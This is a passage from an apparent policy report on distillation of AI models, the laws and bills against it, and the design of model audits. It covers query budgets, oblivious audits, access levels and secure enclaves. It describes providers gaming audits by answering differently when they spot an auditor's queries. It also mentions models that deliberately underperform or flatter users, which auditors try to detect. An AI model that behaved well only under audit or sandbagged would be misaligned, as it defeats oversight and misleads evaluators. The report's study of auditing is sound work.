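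The US Treasury secretary spoke the same month of "watermarks" in Chinese models. If he meant a planted signal, the accuser could let a neutral laboratory run the test with the secret key and publish the counts for both the suspected models and models that nobody suspects. If he meant that the models imitate Claude's phrases or call themselves Claude, they may have learned this from the public web, and calling it a "watermark" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

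The Moonshot employee's joke about training a leading model in 15 days addressed only the timing. Researchers Shen interviewed pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations. But a model can contain real innovations and also have learned from a competitor's answers, so the innovations don't rule out copying either.

The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China rejected the July accusation, as it later did the September ones, and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently. These denials contain no more evidence than the accusations. An accused laboratory could give an independent examiner its training data and records, but this would expose its trade secrets, so a refusal would not prove guilt. Still, large-scale unauthorized access is hard to doubt, because several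 competing companies and government agencies have reported it.

### Contracts and existing law

A provider can close accounts and refuse new ones without going to court. If it sues, its simplest claim is breach of contract. It has to prove only that the customer broke terms they had accepted, not that the model's answers were secret. But the customer may be a reseller or have used a false name, and a laboratory that bought the answers from someone else may never have accepted the terms. Even if the provider wins, it may not be able to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States.

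Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act applies when someone uses improper means to obtain valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A provider would argue that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation, and a copier would argue that learning from a product's behavior is reverse engineering. A model's hidden reasoning fits the definition of a secret much better than its answers, which any customer can buy.

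Ordinary answers may still have some protection in bulk. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking the underlying database, even though anyone could look up the quotes one at a time. A language model is not a database, so the comparison is imperfect. The provider would also have to connect the collected answers to the competing model's abilities. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis, identifies this as the main difficulty with trade-secret claims.

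The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorized access by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a surrogate on ordinary answers therefore probably doesn't violate the act. Someone who uses stolen access keys, or who returns under a new name after a ban, has a weaker defense. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a company violated the act when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. However, the people responsible may be abroad, where the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that suspects are hard to prosecute.

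Copyright helps little because American courts require a human author. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, concludes that the computer-misuse and trade-secret acts are probably not enough against coordinated extraction linked to a state.

These remedies need different evidence. Access logs may justify closing an account, and they can support a computer-misuse case if they also identify a person. A claim that a company built its product from stolen answers needs evidence that the company trained on them. An owner who plans to make such a claim should watermark the model's answers and preserve the records before a dispute begins, because nobody can add a watermark to answers a copier already has.

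### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, the Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it found "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, as quoted by CNAS. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to share information with American AI companies, develop good practices with them, help them coordinate, and "explore a range of measures" against the entities responsible. It imposes no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

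Just Security reports that the companies have so far shared little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. It proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Congress could then protect such sharing by statute. A provider could use shared information to warn others about a network of false accounts. But if one company wrongly flagged a researcher, that researcher could lose access to all the companies' models.

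### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On April 15, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models. According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities of concern have carried out extraction attacks and who supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress every year for three years. Companies could also share information with the government voluntarily and in confidence.

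Under the bill, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also freeze an attacker's property in the United States, but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that presidents can use a threat to bargain only if they are free not to carry it out.

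Reports conflict on how far the bill has progressed. 虎嗅网 stated on July 10 that the House had passed it. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a July 29 report from Taiwan, also mentions only the committee's unanimous vote. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill.

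The evidence therefore shows the bill getting only as far as committee approval, which 虎嗅网 probably mistook for a vote of the whole House. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it. Just Security expected that Congress might attach the measure to the annual defense authorization bill. In that case, the entry for H.R. 8283 might not show its progress, and readers would also need to check the defense bill.

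### Criticism of the bill

The main objection 何 reports is that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. If one provider forbids all training on its answers and another forbids it only for competing products, the same experiment could count as an attack on the first provider's model but not on the second's. A provider could also expose foreign entities to federal sanctions for more kinds of conduct just by editing its terms.

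The proposed alternative would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. It would cover the campaigns that Anthropic described and spare a foreign university that studied a model openly under its own name. But it would miss some copiers, such as a laboratory that uses a real corporate account or buys conversations from a reseller without opening any accounts itself. A separate rule against knowingly buying fraudulently obtained answers could cover some of these cases.

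何 reports that critics also worry the government might rely on what AI companies disclose about their own competitors when compiling the public list. They propose that it publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation. The September advisory shows why this is needed, since its list of sources for DeepSeek contradicts its own dates. A summary could state the type of evidence and the error rate of any test without revealing how a provider detects copiers.

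Just Security sees the list and the annual reports as an improvement in this respect, because the government usually bases sanctions on records it never publishes. It also hopes that the investigations would establish how much distillation contributed to particular models. That would depend on the standard of proof. An assessment that only repeated companies' access logs would not establish distillation's contribution any better than the companies have.

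The critics 何 cites and the Center for Data Innovation want changes that protect legitimate research. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud companies, which would have to check whether customers have ties to a listed laboratory. American businesses that build products on Chinese open-weight models could also face legal uncertainty, particularly if the government froze the assets of the model's developer.

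A second, bipartisan bill is less confrontational. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reported in October that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation. Such guidance could also set standards for evidence, such as which controls a provenance test needs and what false-positive rate is acceptable.

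The government can put a company on the Entity List without a new law. By mid-October, it had still not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy American technology, but it could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. Other Chinese laboratories also adopt abilities from such models and from published methods, according to an analysis cited by Just Security. Sanctions against the original copier would not apply to those laboratories.

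## Giving auditors access without giving the model away

Lawsuits and sanctions apply to people who copy a model without permission, but an auditor usually asks for permission, so the owner has to decide how much access to grant. The amount depends on what the auditor needs to find out, because measuring one property of a model can take far fewer queries than copying it.

### Audit queries and copying queries

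Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender approves men more often than women. The auditor draws n random applications from each group and sends them to the lender's model. If the model approves shares p₁ and p₂ of the two groups, the difference has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The margin is widest when both shares are 50%, and even then about 770 applications per group reduce it to 5 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of features or weights, so the same 1,540 queries are enough for a credit score with eight features or a language model with a trillion parameters.

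The 1,540 yes-or-no answers are almost useless to someone trying to copy the language model. DeepSeek, by comparison, trained its small models on about 800,000 full answers. But if the credit-scoring model is a logistic regression that returns probabilities, someone can copy it with nine queries, fewer than the audit needs.

Narrowing the margin to 1 point raises the number of applications needed to about 19,200 per group. Yan and Zhang (2022) point out in *Active Fairness Auditing* that random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap to within ε. An auditor who knows that the model is linear can instead use its yes-or-no answers to build a copy, then calculate the gap from the copy. The number of queries this takes is roughly proportional to the number of features. A conscientious auditor of a small model can therefore have a good reason to copy it, just as a thief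 would.

### Providers that behave well only for the auditor

The sample size is only sufficient if the provider answers honestly. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used when they searched its advertising library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* to show what a provider can do if it sees an auditor's queries.

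The lender can appear fair by reversing a small share of its answers. Reversing one decision in a group of n changes the measured gap between groups by 1/n, so with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, two reversals can hide a gap of 1 point. If the lender's gap is 10 points and the regulator allows 5, the lender has to reverse 39 of its 1,540 answers.

The auditor can still catch the lender by using applications whose real outcomes it knows, but less reliably when the lender changes so few answers. With 50 such applications, the chance of catching at least one of the 39 reversals is 1 − (1 − 39/1,540)⁵⁰, or 72%. Godinot and colleagues raise the odds by hiding from the lender which answers the auditor checks. The lender first answers a much larger set of applications, say 15,400, and commits to those answers so that it can't change them later. The auditor then looks up 1,540 of them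 by private information retrieval. For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 at the wanted position. The lender combines the list with its table of answers without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

The lender now has to make the whole set look fair. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full set. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to reverse about 700 of the 15,400 answers, and the auditor would have a 90% chance of catching it with the 50 known cases. The auditor still sees only 1,540 answers, so the lender reveals no more of its model than in an ordinary audit. With a small table, each lookup takes about a millisecond. But the method works poorly when one group is small. In a test where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, Godinot and colleagues found that an auditor was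 still unlikely to detect the manipulation, even with 50 known cases.

A company can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays within a set margin of the true value for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its answers in the audit. Such an estimate can take far more queries. Suppose there are 1,000 possible female applicants, the lender never approves men, and its model can approve or reject each woman independently of the others. About 16 random queries give the approval rate for women to within 25 percentage points. But the company could later change its decision on every woman the auditor didn't ask about, so a manipulation-proof estimate with the same margin takes 500 queries. With a million possible female applicants, it would take 500,000.

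The auditor needs fewer queries if it knows what kind of model the company uses, because each answer then rules out many possible models. For a list of H possible models, Yan and Zhang's best method needs at most on the order of ln(H)/ε² queries. Finding the best queries is computationally infeasible in general, so they also give a faster method that needs somewhat more queries. An auditor who has learned the whole model is automatically protected against later changes, so demanding this protection pushes an audit toward extraction.

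In practice, according to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the auditor and the platform agree on a query budget in advance. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room a budget of B queries leaves the company. Let N be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, and s the size of the larger group. The company can then widen the gap by at least

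(N − B) / s

If the lender approves 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women, it could widen the gap by approving the 4,000 men it refused and refusing the 5,000 women it approved, so N is 9,000. With a budget of 1,540, even a perfectly chosen sample leaves the lender free to change 7,460 of these decisions, enough to widen the gap from 10 percentage points to about 85.

That is a worst case, in which the company's model can memorize any set of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap always widened by less than the bound. A second random sample after the audit, using another 1,540 queries, would also reveal a change of this size. Repeating a small audit is usually more practical than designing one whose result must hold forever.

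### Explanations as a shortcut

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, as they do for someone copying the model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied whether changing only one feature, such as sex, ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor sends pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, 299 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

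For a linear model, one exact counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses sex. The changes it makes to the features are proportional to their weights, so if it leaves sex unchanged, the weight of sex is zero. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor partly extracts the model this way, and suggest cryptographic proofs as a remedy.

Other explanations helped less reliably. An anchor describes a range of inputs around a case, nearly all of which get the same answer. In the worst case it gives the auditor no new information, though on census data typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of questions that led to the decision. On credit records, finding out whether a tree with 1,030 nodes used a person's sex took an average of 54 queries with these paths and 905 with random testing. For a tree with 552 nodes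 trained on census data, the averages were 9 and 299.

All these savings depend on the provider telling the truth. Checking that an anchor is accurate can take more queries than the audit would take without explanations. An auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual gets the opposite decision, but confirming that no closer one exists is much harder. If the provider is likely to lie, the auditor does better to test pairs and ignore the explanations.

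### What deeper access finds and exposes

Many audit questions cannot be answered from a sample of decisions. The table lists the main levels of access, which an owner can grant separately.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Unequal treatment, and harmful answers that turn up in tests | Behavior on the inputs sent |
| Probabilities | Rare answers and small shifts in preference | Soft labels, and sometimes a language model's last layer |
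| Raw reasoning traces | Stated plans, and signs that a model is underperforming on purpose | Ready-made training data for a surrogate |
| Gradients and internal activity | Inputs that cause failures, and knowledge that the answers don't show | In some cases, enough to reconstruct weights |
| Weights | The same, without relying on the owner's software | The whole model |
| Training documents | Where a fault came from, and what the developer failed to test | Data and methods that a competitor could reuse |

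*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor must at least be able to query the model. Queries test the actual system without depending on how it works inside, and they carry fewer risks than deeper access. When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs.

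*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes that claim and calls it unsubstantiated. Its main objection to relying on a model's answers is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one proves little. Answers also come from the whole service, so the auditor can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

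If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the probability of each token, the auditor can calculate the chance of that answer directly. If a model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, its reasoning trace may show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. But an audit of 1,540 questions with full traces would also produce more training data than the 1,000 answers used to train s1.

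Gradients let an auditor search for failures systematically by showing which changes to the input bring a model closer to one. Internal activity can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who only tests the model's answers can either find cases of flattery or fail to find them. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics. However, the methods for reading internal activity are imperfect, and a classifier may fail because the auditor built it poorly.

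Auditors also want to train the model further, because a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. They can do all of this without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues compare what an auditor can do with the weights and what an auditor can do through an interface that runs any analysis but never releases them. Copying the weights is the only thing an auditor can't do through such an interface.

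Auditors could learn things from training documents that they can't learn from the model, such as whether the people who rated its answers all came from one country or whether test questions had leaked into its training data. The documents would also supply the training prompts that a tester needs to find out whether distillation weakened a model's refusals, and they could settle whether a developer had trained on a competitor's answers. A rival with enough computing power might learn more from these documents than from many gradients, so the documents need as much protection as the model's internals.

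Access can be risky even when it reveals little about the model. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often need a version of the model without refusals or filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as black-box access because the evaluator sees only answers. Those answers give someone trying to copy the model little more than ordinary answers would, but someone who stole the evaluator's password could ask the model for help with a cyberattack.

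### What evaluators have received

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model's answers, sometimes with reasoning traces, shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. Evaluators also received little information. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The statement was useful, but METR could not check it.

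Government institutes got more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of their design, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. Some evaluators have also been given token probabilities or the ability to train a model on their own data. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had full access to the internals of a closed model, and of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

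Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announces expanded, "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

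On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which included employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

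The argument for putting evaluators inside the company is that the finished model is only one source of risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the risk then depends on which uses it monitors and how it responds to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but no number of queries to the released model would reveal what the company monitors or how it responds.

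### Keeping the model inside

An owner can give auditors deep access while keeping the weights on its own computers. The simplest way is to bring the auditors to the model, as METR's arrangement does. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear plants in the same way. On site, auditors can follow up on whatever they find, and the company can control their devices and log what they open. But travel and supervision are expensive, and the company may see what the auditors are testing. An auditor who visits several laboratories could also carry ideas between them from memory, although Casper and colleagues note that employees who change jobs do the same and that developers regularly try to recruit from one another.

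Remote access is cheaper. In one design, the auditor receives an imitation of the model and its data, writes an analysis that works on the imitation, and submits it to run on the real model. The owner returns only the result. If each result is a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, it carries under 7 bits, and 10,000 results amount to about 8 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out this way. A few bits can still reveal a secret, such as whether the developer trained on a certain data set, so someone has to review what each analysis computes as well as how much data it returns.

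The owner can also offer a fixed menu of analyses. This makes review easy, but the auditor can find only the faults those analyses reveal, so the owner decides which faults stay hidden. A more flexible interface can reveal too much about the model. Casper and colleagues warn that some harmless-looking outputs, such as the products of weights and the activity of the neurons that feed into them, allow someone to reconstruct parameters. They suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and a third party decides.

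Special hardware could protect both sides. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's operator read its data. The developer could load the model and the auditor could load the test, and neither would see what the other had loaded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the software group OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did this on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

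Cryptographic proofs need no trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a system in which a company first proves that its secret model meets a fairness standard. As customers use the service, the company commits to a record of each query and answer. It later proves that the gap between groups in those records is below a public threshold and that the answers came from the certified model. This addresses providers that falsify their records or switch models after the audit.

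Proving facts about a batch of records takes much less computation than proving each answer separately. But Charnock and colleagues think such tools still have to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large models. A proof also covers only the property the two sides chose in advance. For example, a proof that a gap is under 5 points wouldn't reveal that the model penalizes part-time workers.

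Secure rooms and contracts can prevent leaks, but they don't guarantee that the auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two unattainable for now. Reaching them would require, among other things, a way to account for a company's computing power, which could reveal a large model that the company never showed the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They would also let companies publish shortened reports, with the full version going to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Redactions such as those Anthropic can require would then be less worrying, because someone outside the audit could check whether they protected a secret or hid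 something embarrassing.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and to provide adequate cybersecurity for them and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access for this purpose through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

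According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, appropriate time means at least 20 business days, compared with the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For monitoring after release, evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and its reasoning traces. Depending on the risk and the type of test, they should also get material such as the system prompt, training data and earlier results.

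The code doesn't say exactly which kind of model access is appropriate. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues take best practice to mean access to answers and traces. In their reading, the state of the art adds token probabilities and the ability to train the model further, and innovative methods add gradients and internal activity. They believe companies could offer state-of-the-art access now without much risk to security. A company could defend a narrower reading of the code.

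On security, the code asks signatories to state which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders, and to control access to unreleased weights. An evaluator with an account on the company's network is a potential insider, so the company must secure each new form of access it grants. It can give evaluators access and still meet its security duties by letting them work on the company's own servers, with expiring accounts and logs of their activity.

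### Audits without an invitation

Many researchers work under the same terms as any customer. These terms often forbid both reverse engineering and distillation, and building a surrogate to explain a model may break both rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles. A federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A provider can still sue for breach of contract, or end most studies by closing the researcher's account.

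A safe harbor would protect researchers who follow certain rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith evaluators or suspend their accounts, with universities or other independent bodies helping to decide who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors for researchers and auditors who comply with established best practices.

Providers have reasons to resist a safe harbor for researchers. A promise not to suspend researchers could stop them from quickly closing the accounts of copiers who pose as researchers. A provider may also fear that a researcher will publish a way around its safeguards before it can respond. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drafted safe harbor could leave nobody liable for the harm that research causes.

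These objections support limits on what researchers may do. Besides requiring researchers to register, the rules could give the provider time to fix a dangerous fault before publication and forbid using the answers to train a commercial model. The provider could keep the right to suspend an account before investigating, provided that an independent body could review suspensions quickly. A surrogate of a simple model may reproduce nearly the whole product, so it needs a separate rule. The researcher could publish the faults and show the surrogate only to a reviewer.

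### An access plan for a lender

Suppose the regulator now audits a lender that uses a neural network with 40 features. The regulator allows a gap of 5 points between men and women, and wants to know what causes any larger gap. Under the plan, the regulator gets deeper access only when simpler tests find a problem.

| Question | Access | What the auditor takes away |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap? | 1,540 decisions, looked up secretly among 15,400 | Approve or refuse for each |
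| Are the answers honest? | 50 of the 1,540 are cases whose outcomes applicants reported | Number of mismatches |
| Does sex itself change decisions? | 300 pairs that differ only in sex, hidden among pairs that differ in other features | Approve or refuse for each |
| What causes a gap above 5 points? | Two weeks on site with gradients and training records | Averages over large groups, and written findings |
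| Does the result still hold? | A new sample after each major update, and at least once a year | Approve or refuse for each |

If the network doesn't take sex as an input, the pairs can test a feature that may stand in for it, such as part-time work. The lender reviews what leaves the building during the two weeks and can object to releasing a trade secret. The regulator decides any dispute, so the lender can't delete a finding just because it is unwelcome.

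In the first three tests, the auditor receives 2,140 decisions without probabilities or explanations. That could still be enough to train a rough copy. In Aïvodji and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS records, a surrogate trained on 1,192 such decisions reached 85% fidelity. Allowing fewer queries would make the gap harder to measure, so the plan instead restricts who can use the decisions. The regulator keeps them on its own computers, deletes them once the lender can no longer appeal, and bars the auditors from working for another lender for a year.

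On site, the auditors may also fit a readable decision tree to the network to find out which applicants account for the gap. They check the tree against the network by changing one feature at a time, and the tree stays with the lender. The public report gives the size of the gap, its margin of error and the features responsible. A refused applicant gets the reasons for their refusal, which they can use without learning how the lender treats everyone else.
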